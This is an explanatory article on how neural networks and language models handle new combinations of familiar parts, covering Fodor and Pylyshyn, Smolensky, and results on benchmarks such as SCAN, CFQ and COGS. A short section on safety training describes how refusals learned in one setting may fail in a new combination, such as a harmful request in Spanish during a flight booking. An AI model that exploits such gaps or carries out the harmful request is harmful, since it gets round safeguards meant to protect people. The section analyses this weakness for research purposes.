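# Compositional generalization in neural networks: how models handle new combinations of familiar elements

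## What it means to combine familiar parts in a new way

Compositional generalization is the ability of a neural network to correctly handle a combination of parts when its training included each part but not the combination. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A training procedure tunes these numbers on examples. In the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether such networks could explain human thought, and much of the argument was about this ability. It now matters in practice to people who build AI systems, because users keep making requests that don't match any training example.

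Suppose a network learns to describe pictures of animals. Its training pictures include a black dog and a white cat, but no black cat. In the test, it must describe a picture of a black cat.

| | cat | dog | horse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black | test | training | training |
| white | training | training | training |
| brown | training | training | training |

Colour and species are the *factors* here, the ways in which the inputs vary. Each factor has *values*, such as black for colour and cat for species. A *combination* is one choice of value for every factor, so the grid has nine. A *held-out split* is a division of the data that keeps chosen combinations out of training and uses them for testing. The network generalizes compositionally if it gets the held-out cell right. The same terms apply beyond pictures. For a system that answers requests, the factors might be language and type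 of task, with Spanish and booking a flight among their values. A combination can also be a choice and ordering of known operations, such as translating a text and then shortening it.

The other cells of the grid also matter. If the training data contained only black dogs and white cats, every black thing would be a dog, and the network could not tell whether "black" refers to colour or shape. *Coverage* means which values, pairs of values and larger combinations appear in the training data, and how often. Data can include every value but not every pair, or every pair but not every larger combination. For example, with size as a third factor, training might include small black dogs, large black cats and small white cats, which together contain every pair of values in "small black cat" but not the full combination.

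### Longer inputs and new parts

A test can also be new in ways that have little to do with recombination, as when a network is tested on a green cat but nothing green appeared in its training data. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn made this distinction for human language by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. Such a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers never have such gaps with sentences, but they do with vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help them with "deciduous conifer".

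Recombining familiar parts is also different from handling longer sentences. Someone who understands "the dog that chased the cat" can usually understand "the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat", and so on as the sentence grows. Linguists call this open-ended capacity *productivity*, and it had long been the basis of the standard argument that thought must have internal structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the argument sound but set it aside because their opponents could deny that the capacity is unbounded. People fail to understand even some quite short sentences, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", so human competence may simply be finite. Fodor and Pylyshyn instead based their case on *systematicity*, the ability to recombine known parts at familiar length and depth. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".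 This argument doesn't assume that human capacities are infinite.

Separating length from recombination is also useful when testing networks. A network that is good at recombining familiar parts may still fail on a long input because it loses track of positions or runs short of memory. If a test changes both the length and the pairing of parts, we can't tell which change caused a failure.

### Why training cannot contain every combination

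Training on every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of factors grows, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With *k* factors of *v* values each, there are *k* × *v* parts to learn and *v*^*k* combinations. Ten factors with ten values each give 100 parts and 10^10 (ten billion) combinations. A billion training examples, each a different combination, would cover a tenth of these, or a hundredth if there were an eleventh factor.

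A request to an AI system can easily vary in ten ways: its language, topic, type of task, tone, length, output format, available tools, attached documents, stated purpose and the conversation that came before it. With ten values for each factor, there are ten billion combinations. Many will never come up, and many differ in ways that don't change the right answer, but someone has to know which ones those are. There are only 4,500 pairs of values, and a modest set of tests can cover them all. However, as in the small black cat example, covering every pair doesn't establish how a model will handle larger combinations.

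So most cells stay empty, and the filled cells do not by themselves determine what belongs in the empty ones. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) proved a version of this for scenes in which the number of objects and the relations between them vary. One of their examples is a car at a crossing. Under one rule, the car brakes if any of the signals controlling it is set to "walk". Under another, it brakes if an odd number of them are. As long as no car in the data has more than one signal, the two rules produce exactly the same observations, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. But if a car has two signals, both at "walk", and nobody is crossing, it brakes 80% of the time under the first rule and 20% under the second (without noise, such as inattentive drivers, these would be 100% and 0%).

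That example adds a signal as well as rearranging familiar ones, so it is not a pure case of systematicity, but the same logic applies to the animals. The rule "name the colour and the species" fits the eight training cells perfectly, and so does "name the colour and the species, but call a black cat a brown horse". The second rule is implausible, but the training data don't rule it out. The network's design, its training procedure, or an assumption about how the world is structured has to favour the first.

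### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that neural networks had nothing to play this role. They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity it receives from other units and changes its state accordingly. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly activity passes along it, and these weights are the network's only memory. In the rival view, which they called Classical, thinking operates on symbols built from smaller symbols, much as sentences are built from words, and the operations depend on how the symbols are built.

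Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The same operation works for "C and D" and any other conjunction, however complex its parts. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no internal parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and the machine would run the same way if somebody swapped the labels. It can infer C from "C and D" only if it also has a node for "C and D" with the right connection, which having a node for "A and B" doesn't guarantee.

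The argument from systematicity starts from the observation that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The Classical view explains this because both thoughts consist of the same parts, and the same operations apply to them. If each thought were a node without parts, a mind that could think only one of them would be just as possible as a mind that could think both. Such gaps would then be common, but they are not common in human thought or, according to the argument, probably in animal thought.

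Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can be systematic, since a network can realize virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs and one could always build networks that have the second node whenever they have the first. But they argued that building networks this way only stipulates the result. They asked for a mechanism that makes systematic networks the ones that actually arise. Learning did not seem to them to be such a mechanism, because it adjusts weights according to how often things occur together in experience, that is, according to coverage.

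They did allow that knowing the parts helps only to the extent that each part makes about the same contribution wherever it occurs. Someone who knows "kicked" and "bucket" still can't work out the meaning of idioms like "the man kicked the bucket", however skilled they are at recombining familiar words.

The argument left connectionists with a dilemma. A network whose internal states have no structure does not explain systematicity. If the states do have structure and the processing responds to it, then the network is a Classical symbol system implemented in units and weights, and the symbols explain the systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to using networks to implement symbol systems, but they thought this role made networks about as relevant to psychology as biophysics is.

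### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist at the University of Colorado, tried to get between the horns. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a recipe for storing a structure in a pattern of activity spread over many units. A structure is a set of roles with something filling each of them. The string "aba" has the roles first, second and third position, filled by a, b and a. Every filler and every role gets its own vector, meaning a list of numbers that serve as activity levels. To bind a filler **f** to a role **r**, multiply each number in **f** by each number in **r**, which is the tensor product **f** ⊗ **r**. Then add up the bindings:

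"aba" = **a** ⊗ **r₁** + **b** ⊗ **r₂** + **a** ⊗ **r₃**

For example, leaving the verb aside, let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). John as lover gives (1, 1, 2, 2), the girl as loved one gives (3, −3, 1, −1), and "John loves the girl" is their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1). Swapping the roles gives (4, 2, 3, −1). The two sentences have different codes made from the same four vectors, and no single number in either code represents John alone. John's vector can still be recovered from the first code, because taking the dot product of each pair of numbers, (4, −2) and (3, 1), with the lover role's vector gives (2, 4), which is John's vector doubled. Smolensky proved that such recovery is exact as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity.

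The tensor product directly answers one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections. They objected to networks that represent "John as lover" and "John as loved one" with unrelated features, because nothing then connects the two. In the tensor product, both representations are made by multiplying the same vector for John by a vector for his role.

Smolensky also noted, as a limitation, that the strings ax, bx, ay and by share too many bindings for their vectors to be independent of one another. If a and b stand for black and white, and x and y for cat and dog, the code for "black cat" must equal the code for "black dog" plus that for "white cat" minus that for "white dog". This limitation looks rather useful for generalization, because the codes for any three of the combinations determine the code for the fourth.

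Smolensky rejected the charge that he was merely implementing symbols. He thought a network that only ran symbolic rules would be as brittle as the symbolic AI programs of the time and would miss the point of using a network. In his view, symbols usefully described the information in the network, but the processing should consist of many soft constraints acting in parallel. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of Classical trees and maintained that the solution still did not work.

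Smolensky showed that a pattern of activity can carry structure, so a representation spread over many units can still have parts. But he did not show that a network would learn to use such a code. He designed it by hand, partly because he thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak to find one. His reply therefore did not meet the demand for a mechanism. That problem is now much easier to study, because some trained networks recombine words and ideas fluently and researchers can test where this ability fails. Good test results would not settle the philosophical dispute, however. As the essay *The AI Compositionality Debate* points out, a network might succeed because training has built a symbol system inside it or because it uses some other kind of structure, and behaviour alone cannot show which.

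### Language models and safety training

Most of the networks at issue today are language models, which take in text and predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers train them in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge and skill. The pretrained network will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of material, such as example answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks with a checkable result. *Safety training* is the part of this further training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and act without causing harm. For instance, developers might give the model requests for help with a poisoning and adjust it to make refusals more likely and helpful answers less likely.

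Safety training may not cover the same situations as the training that produced the model's abilities. For example, all the examples of refusal might be responses to English questions in a chat window, while the model learned Spanish in pretraining and flight booking through practice with software tools. If a harmful request then arrives in Spanish halfway through a flight booking, every part of the situation is familiar but the combination is new, so the model's skill, its tendency to refuse, or both may fail to carry over. If the skill fails, the model will botch the task and probably do little damage, but if only the refusal fails, the model will carry out the harmful request competently.

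That leaves open whether a network's ability carries over to new combinations of familiar parts and, where it does, whether safe behaviour carries over too. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

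## Benchmarks that hold out combinations

To test whether a network can handle new combinations, researchers have to know which combinations it saw in training. This is nearly impossible with ordinary text, so the standard tests use artificial data generated by a fixed set of rules. The rules specify the parts and how they can be joined, and researchers choose which combinations to leave out of training. Most of the results below come from three such benchmarks, SCAN, CFQ and COGS. In each, the network reads a sentence and writes its meaning in a formal code, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

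### SCAN: commands and actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN out of simple navigation commands. The network has to turn each command into a sequence of actions, for example:

"jump around right" → RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

RTURN is a right turn, and "around" means doing the action at each step of a full circle. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, "opposite" turns the agent backwards first, and "and" and "after" join two commands. The language's 13 words yield 20,910 commands.

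Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. When the training set was a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. None of those remaining commands were in the training set, but their halves had usually appeared there many times as parts of other commands.

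The "jump" split is much harder. The training set includes "jump" only on its own, along with every use of the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The test commands put "jump" into these familiar patterns. The best network got 1.2% of them right, though by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard they should be easy for anyone who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump".

The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. The network did better because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left", which becomes LTURN WALK. These examples train the network to use a left turn in longer sequences. In training, JUMP occurs only as the answer to the bare word "jump", and the network's internal representation of "jump" did not come to resemble that of any other verb.

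One could object that nothing in the training data marks "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni conceded that the setup might be too opaque for a network, so they added a few composed "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3% with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the rule would need only one or two examples, but the network's accuracy rose gradually as more were added. Even the network that succeeded on "turn left" could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

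A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), addressed the objection by holding out combinations of words that the network already knew from other combinations, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN might not mean much either, because the benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

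SCAN also has a length split, which trains networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce outputs of the correct length, accuracy rose to 60.2%, so much of the failure came from stopping too early.

### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

Each SCAN split tests one gap that somebody thought of. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a general measure of how far the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Their benchmark, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network must translate each one into a query for Freebase, a database of facts. A short example, with M0 standing in for a name, is:

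"Was M0 a screenwriter" → select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}

Keysers and colleagues call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. For example, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same atoms equally often, but the compounds differ. In CFQ itself, the atoms are the 443 rules that generate the data, and the compounds are the patterns in which the rules apply together.

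A good split should keep the atoms' frequencies alike and make the compounds' frequencies as different as possible. To measure this, let *p* be an item's share of the training set and *q* its share of the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*^α *q*^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all items (all atoms or all compounds) and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the two sets have identical shares, *D* is 0. If they have nothing in common, *D* is 1.

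Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. If a dataset had only two compounds, which made up 90% and 10% of the training set but 10% and 90% of the test set, the divergence would be 0.4 with α at 0.5 but only about 0.15 with α at 0.1. The lower setting treats a compound that is rare in training almost as if it were common, because whether a compound appears in training at all matters much more here than how often it appears.

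An algorithm then assigns questions to training or test to raise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting *maximum compound divergence* splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained three types of network on about 96,000 questions. All three got more than 95% right on a random split and less than 20% on the maximum divergence splits. On splits in between, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%. A typical error was leaving out part of the question, such as "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?".

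A general measure makes it hard to say what a given split tests. The algorithm mixes many kinds of novelty, and some test compounds may still occur in training.

### COGS: new words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made this criticism of CFQ and went back to gaps that a linguist would recognize. In their benchmark, the network translates English sentences into logical formulas. One training item is:

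"A hedgehog ate the cake" → \*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The formula describes an event, x₂, in which a hedgehog eats a cake. Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. In the training data, "hedgehog" never appears as the object of a verb, but the test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog".

COGS has 21 such gaps, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen are *lexical*, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes handling these cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three are *structural*. In one, training attaches phrases like "on the plate" only to objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test attaches them to subjects ("The cake on the table burned").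 The remaining two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than training does, so they test depth rather than systematicity.

The networks Kim and Linzen trained from scratch were 96–99% accurate on new sentences of the kind seen in training and 16–35% accurate on the held-out combinations. Nearly all their correct answers on the held-out combinations were for lexical cases, and accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero.

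These scores depend partly on the benchmark's notation for meanings. A network that wrote x₅ in place of x₄ throughout the hedgehog formula would express the same meaning but get no credit. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the output format that strongly affect scores and argued that they undermine COGS as a test of meaning. But the format can't explain all the failures. In Kim and Linzen's error analysis, wrong numbering alone explained only 0.5% of the failures on deeper nesting, while in 90.3% of them the network ended its answer too early.

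### The same networks, trained better

Some of the failures were due to how the models were trained. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) retested Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on these benchmarks. They raised accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% without any new mechanism for composition.

Most of the gain came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, a standard precaution that ends training once the network stops improving on a set of validation examples. Their validation sentences were of the familiar kind, which a network masters quickly, but its accuracy on the held-out combinations keeps rising long afterwards. When Csordás and colleagues switched off only early stopping in the original code, accuracy reached 65%. The original setup was also sensitive to the random seed. Changing it from 1 to 2 cut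 the final accuracy to 2.5%.

For the SCAN length split, Csordás and colleagues had the network encode the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. It then reached 100% accuracy when training included sequences of up to 26 actions, but only 20% with the original limit of 22. The lower limit also removes some combinations from training entirely, and 80% of the test commands contain one of them. The change therefore largely solved the problem of length, but not that of missing combinations. The improved networks also gained little on the maximum divergence splits of CFQ, where they averaged 20%, compared with 19% before.

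So a low score on one of these benchmarks doesn't show that a type of network can't recombine parts. Csordás and colleagues also found that networks scoring close to 100% on familiar combinations differed enormously on new ones, so scores on familiar combinations are little help in choosing between networks. They had to use the test combinations to discover this, and anyone who does so while developing a network risks tuning it to the test. They recommended that future benchmarks include a second set of held-out combinations for use during development.

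### Prompts that split the problem

Another approach uses language models, which can take instructions and worked examples in the prompt (their input text) without any change to their weights. *Least-to-most prompting* breaks a problem into smaller ones. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the first prompt has the model list the subproblems "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translates these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) report in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that an earlier team reached 99.7% on SCAN this way, with 14 worked translations in the prompt.

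CFQ questions are harder to break into parts, because a phrase's translation can depend on its context. "Art director" becomes a relation to a film in one question and a type of person in another. Drozdov and colleagues therefore had the model analyse the grammar of each question first. A program then picked worked examples that covered as many parts of the question as possible, and the model translated a series of simpler questions leading up to the full one. The model's accuracy was 95% on CFQ's maximum divergence splits and 99.2% on COGS.

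The scores are impressive, but people supplied much of the structure. They wrote the prompts that teach the model how to break a sentence into parts, and they designed the search for examples that cover those parts. For COGS, they hand-picked the pool of 89 examples to include the verbs and verb phrases the model would need. They also used simplified outputs, including a version of the COGS formulas without numbered variables. The results show that a language model can combine the parts when a procedure supplies them in the right order, but not whether it would find them unaided.

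### Practice at recombining

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a network to learn new languages from a handful of examples, rather than training it on one language and hoping it would become systematic. They call the method *meta-learning for compositionality*.

The best way to understand it is to try the test that they gave to people. The words are invented and the answers are coloured circles:

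| Instruction | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

In one experiment, 25 people studied 14 examples of made-up instructions that stand for sequences of colors, then answered 10 new ones. The answer to one such instruction, "wif blicket dax kiki lug", is blue green red green. "Kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so the blue of "lug" comes before the green red green of "wif blicket dax". Participants were right 80.7% of the time overall and 72.5% of the time on answers longer than any in the examples.

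The network was a small standard Transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 *episodes*, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode, the network received some study examples and a new instruction, then produced an answer, and training adjusted its weights to bring that answer closer to the target. Because "dax" meant something different each time, storing its meaning in the weights was no use, but the skill of inferring meanings from the examples and combining them carried over between episodes. For the final test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the language they had tested people on, which had not occurred in training.

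The most systematic version of the network got every instruction right when it gave its single most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, close to the human figure. Its mistakes also resembled people's. For example, both sometimes translated each word into exactly one circle, as if "fep" were a colour. Part of this resemblance was built in, because Lake and Baroni had replaced the correct answer in a fifth of the training cases with one containing a typical human error, a proportion they chose to match the human error rate. A network of the same design, trained in the usual way on the 14 study examples, got none of the new instructions right, which is stronger evidence that the method works.

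Lake and Baroni then applied the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words between episodes, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another. The table gives the percentage of held-out combinations that each network got right.

| Held-out combinations | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
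| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, lexical cases | 93.92 | 99.13 |

The meta-trained network, however, got nothing right on the SCAN length split or the three structural cases of COGS. Lake and Baroni argue that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks the network was trained on, even if the combination is new. Shuffling words trains the network to put new words into known structures, but not to build new structures.

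This training process partly provides the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. It reliably turns an ordinary network into a systematic one without anyone designing the internal code by hand. But somebody still has to choose the practice tasks, and the network's systematicity is limited to roughly what those tasks cover.

### From words to shapes

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried the same method on spatial puzzles. Each puzzle shows coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid, before and after a change. An object's shape, its colour and a particular neighbouring object each signal one change. In one puzzle, the shape signals a clockwise rotation, the colour a move to the right, and the neighbour an extension to the left. The solver sees six examples with a single signal and six with a pair of signals, and must then work out what happens to an object with all three.

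Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 5.7 million parameters on about 83,000 such puzzles. None of the three-change combinations in the test appeared in training. They compared the network with three general-purpose language models and with an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specialized for grid puzzles. They also ran an easier version of the task that gives the solver three examples of the exact combination it must apply. The figures are percentages of grids correct in every cell.

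| Model | Examples show the same triple | Examples show only singles and pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04 | 0.53 |
| Specialized 8-billion model | 95.71 | 0.70 |
| The same, with test-time training | not tested | 78.20 |
| Meta-trained network | 99.92 | 78.26 |

o3-mini could often copy a combination of three changes that it had seen, but it almost never assembled one from its parts. In over 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three changes. The specialized model failed in the same way until it underwent test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the study examples before it answers.

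The small network had practised on tens of thousands of puzzles in exactly this format and can do nothing else, while the general models had only the prompt to go on. This suggests that the right practice mattered more here than a thousandfold difference in size, but not that a tiny network reasons better than a large language model. The general models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

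Mondorf and colleagues also tested how accuracy depended on which examples the network saw. Averaged over four divisions of the data, the small network got 86.7% right with all the examples. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% without the single-signal examples and to 21.0% without the pairs. For this network, seeing each pair of changes helped far more in working out the triple than seeing each change alone.

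### Rewarding correct answers

Ordinary training on these benchmarks teaches a model to imitate the correct output one piece at a time. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, asked whether it would help to reward the finished answer instead. They took two language models with 7 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, first trained them by imitation, and then let them practise. For each question the model wrote eight answers, each of which earned a reward of 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. The training made an answer more probable or less probable according to its advantage:

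advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A second version of the reward gave partial credit for using the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern.

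Accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark. On COGS, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 81.1% to 83.9% with the simple reward, and on the maximum divergence splits of CFQ from 81.1% to 83.1%. On the SCAN length split, the best result for either model was 23.4%.

Fu and Liu also checked whether any of ten attempts was correct. On the SCAN length split, the imitation-trained model was right 11.0% of the time with one attempt and 23.8% with ten. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. The training made the model much more likely to be right on the first attempt, but hardly more likely to be right within ten. The formula suggests this is because, with the simple reward, the model has nothing to learn from when all eight answers are wrong, since they all earn the same reward. Partial credit avoids this problem in principle, but it made little difference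 to the result with ten attempts.

### Correct outputs without the structure

All of these results come from counting correct outputs. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that such counts don't show whether a model understands how the examples are put together. They propose showing a model a complete set of examples and asking it to write a program that reproduces them.

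In their task, a string of four letters determines a pattern on a 4 × 4 grid. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the 16 cells, so there are 16 possible strings. A program that captures this structure needs a table with only eight entries, one for each value of each letter. Each entry links one letter to four cells, so the table's size, counted in letters and cells, is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that ignores the structure can list all 16 strings with their grids, in a table of size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320.

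When each letter controlled one row of the grid, o3-mini's programs had an average size of 47 and got an average of 0.27 of the 16 grids wrong. When each letter controlled four cells scattered at random, the average size was 318 and the average number of wrong grids was 0.07. Both sets of outputs were nearly perfect, but in the scattered case the model had written a list, so the outputs alone reveal little about how a program works. The list doesn't prove that the model was unable to find the structure, since a list is a safe way to meet the request.

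A list of stored answers can only succeed on examples its author has seen, so a model that hasn't grasped the structure would have to guess on a new combination. Researchers therefore usually defend output scores by arguing that the test combinations are unseen, but this has become very hard to establish for language models.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

The networks that Kim and Linzen tested had learned only from the COGS training set. If "hedgehog" never appeared there as an object, it was new to them in that role. A language model, however, is pretrained on text in which people have written many times about feeding, rescuing and photographing hedgehogs, so the combination is not new to the model even if the COGS training set omits it. Xu and colleagues call this *combination leakage*, and they argue that it gets worse as pretraining data grow.

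Leakage can take several forms. The model may have been trained on the test itself, since Lake and Baroni published SCAN online with all its answers. It may have been trained on the same combination of words without the benchmark's formal code, as with the hedgehogs. Or it may have learned a background fact that makes the problem easier, such as that "jump" behaves like "walk", which the SCAN networks of 2017 had no way to learn. Using such a fact seems like a perfectly good way to generalize, while reproducing a stored answer is not generalization, but both produce the same correct output.

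Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a test combination appeared in it. Even with full access, searching for the exact test sentence would not be enough, because the same combination could appear in a paraphrase, in another language or as part of a longer text. Someone would have to decide how close a match must be to count as the model having seen the combination.

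Leakage casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. It could have contributed to the 99.2% on COGS that Drozdov and colleagues obtained by prompting, though nobody can say how much. It is much less likely to have lowered a score, so the scores below 24% that Fu and Liu's pretrained models got on the SCAN length split are evidence of a limit in those models. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by inventing the material, as with "dax" and "fep", or by training a small network from scratch on data they control. But invented material is necessarily far from the requests people make of AI systems, and the small networks are not the systems people use. Even a complete record of the training data would not settle which combinations are new, because two different sequences of operations can amount to the same function, so a model may already have been trained on a combination described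 in another way.

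## When an unseen combination is not a new problem

Doubling a number and then adding two gives the same result as adding one and then doubling. A model that has learned the first procedure as a single function can also get the second right if it treats the two as the same function, without working out how the steps combine. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call such procedures *composition equivalent*. They argue that equivalents account for most of the apparent success of *direct models*, which output only the final answer, whereas *step-by-step models* also write the result of each operation.

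Two sequences of operations, F and G, are equivalent on a set of inputs if F(x) = G(x) for every x in the set. The paper's main example uses three functions on strings of letters. Filter keeps only the vowels, mode returns the most frequent letter, and sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.

| Order of operations | "banana" | "pepper" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| filter, mode, sort | aaa → a → a | ee → e → e |
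| mode, sort, filter | a → a → a | p → p → nothing |

Whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, both orders return that vowel. The two orders therefore give the same result on strings like "banana" but not on strings like "pepper".

If A is the set of training sequences and B the set of test sequences, the share of the test that has an equivalent in training is

δ = (number of sequences in B equivalent to at least one sequence in A) / (number of sequences in B)

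When δ is 0, every test sequence computes a function that no training sequence computes. When δ is 1, every test sequence is still new, but each computes the same function as some training sequence.

### Lookups and string functions

Pruthi and colleagues built one dataset with no equivalents and one with many. The first uses six random lookups. Each replaces every letter with a different one, say every "a" with "q", and no two letters get the same replacement. Changing the order of random lookups almost always changes the overall lookup. They compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and found no duplicates.

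The second dataset uses filter, mode, sort and three other string functions. Shift moves each letter one place along the alphabet, concatenate joins two strings, and union joins them but drops repeated letters. Concatenate and union give the same result if no letter repeats. Sort and shift usually give the same result in either order. For example, "cab" becomes "bcd" both ways. The order can change the result only if the string contains z, which shifts to a.

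The models were small three-layer Transformers. Each trained on 100,000 examples covering a random 80% of the possible function sequences of a single length, between two and six functions. They learned the training sequences perfectly and got 90–100% right when they applied those sequences to new strings.

On new sequences of lookups, the direct models got 0% right at every length, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. The direct models did much better on the string functions, especially in sequences of four to six.

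Padding the sequences with steps that do nothing also made direct models nearly perfect on lookups. Six lookups and one empty step can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but moving the empty step doesn't change the function, so each sequence has six equivalents. If a random fifth of the sequences goes into the test, the chance that a test sequence has no equivalent in training is about one in 16,000. A model can therefore pass this apparent test of recombination by learning to ignore the empty step.

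Direct models scored 0% on unpadded lookups. They never see what any single lookup does, but the training data usually still determine the answer. If "P then Q" is missing, for example, its result can be found by running "P then S", undoing "R then S", and running "R then Q". The S and R steps cancel, leaving P followed by Q. Direct models did not find any such solution. Step-by-step models had an easier problem because their training examples showed the effect of each lookup separately.

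### Keeping equivalents out of the test

To test this more directly, Pruthi and colleagues took all 720 orders of the six string functions and varied how many equivalent orders the training and test sets shared. They ran each pair of orders on 1,000 strings and linked the two if they gave the same output for at least 1% of the strings. They treated each connected group as a class, which produced 14 classes. They then either kept each class entirely within the training set or the test set, or swapped members between the two sets.

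Accuracy for direct models was 0.04 when training and test shared no classes and 0.70 when every test sequence had a classmate in training. The result depends heavily on the 1% threshold:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, none shared | Accuracy, all shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

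A stricter definition of equivalence makes the models look better on supposedly new functions. At the 95% threshold, two sequences that agree on 90% of strings count as different, so one can be in training and the other in the "none shared" test. A model that treats the test sequence as the training one will be right on 90% of strings. The 0.84 therefore comes largely from near-equivalents that the strict threshold counts as different.

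Having an equivalent in training is not enough. In another set of runs, accuracy was 10% when half the test sequences had equivalents, 45% when 70% did, and 78% when all did. If one equivalent were sufficient, accuracy should have been about 39% when half the sequences had one. Some classes have only four to six members, which leaves few examples to learn from. In the padded lookups, models needed to see four or five of a class's seven members before they could handle the rest.

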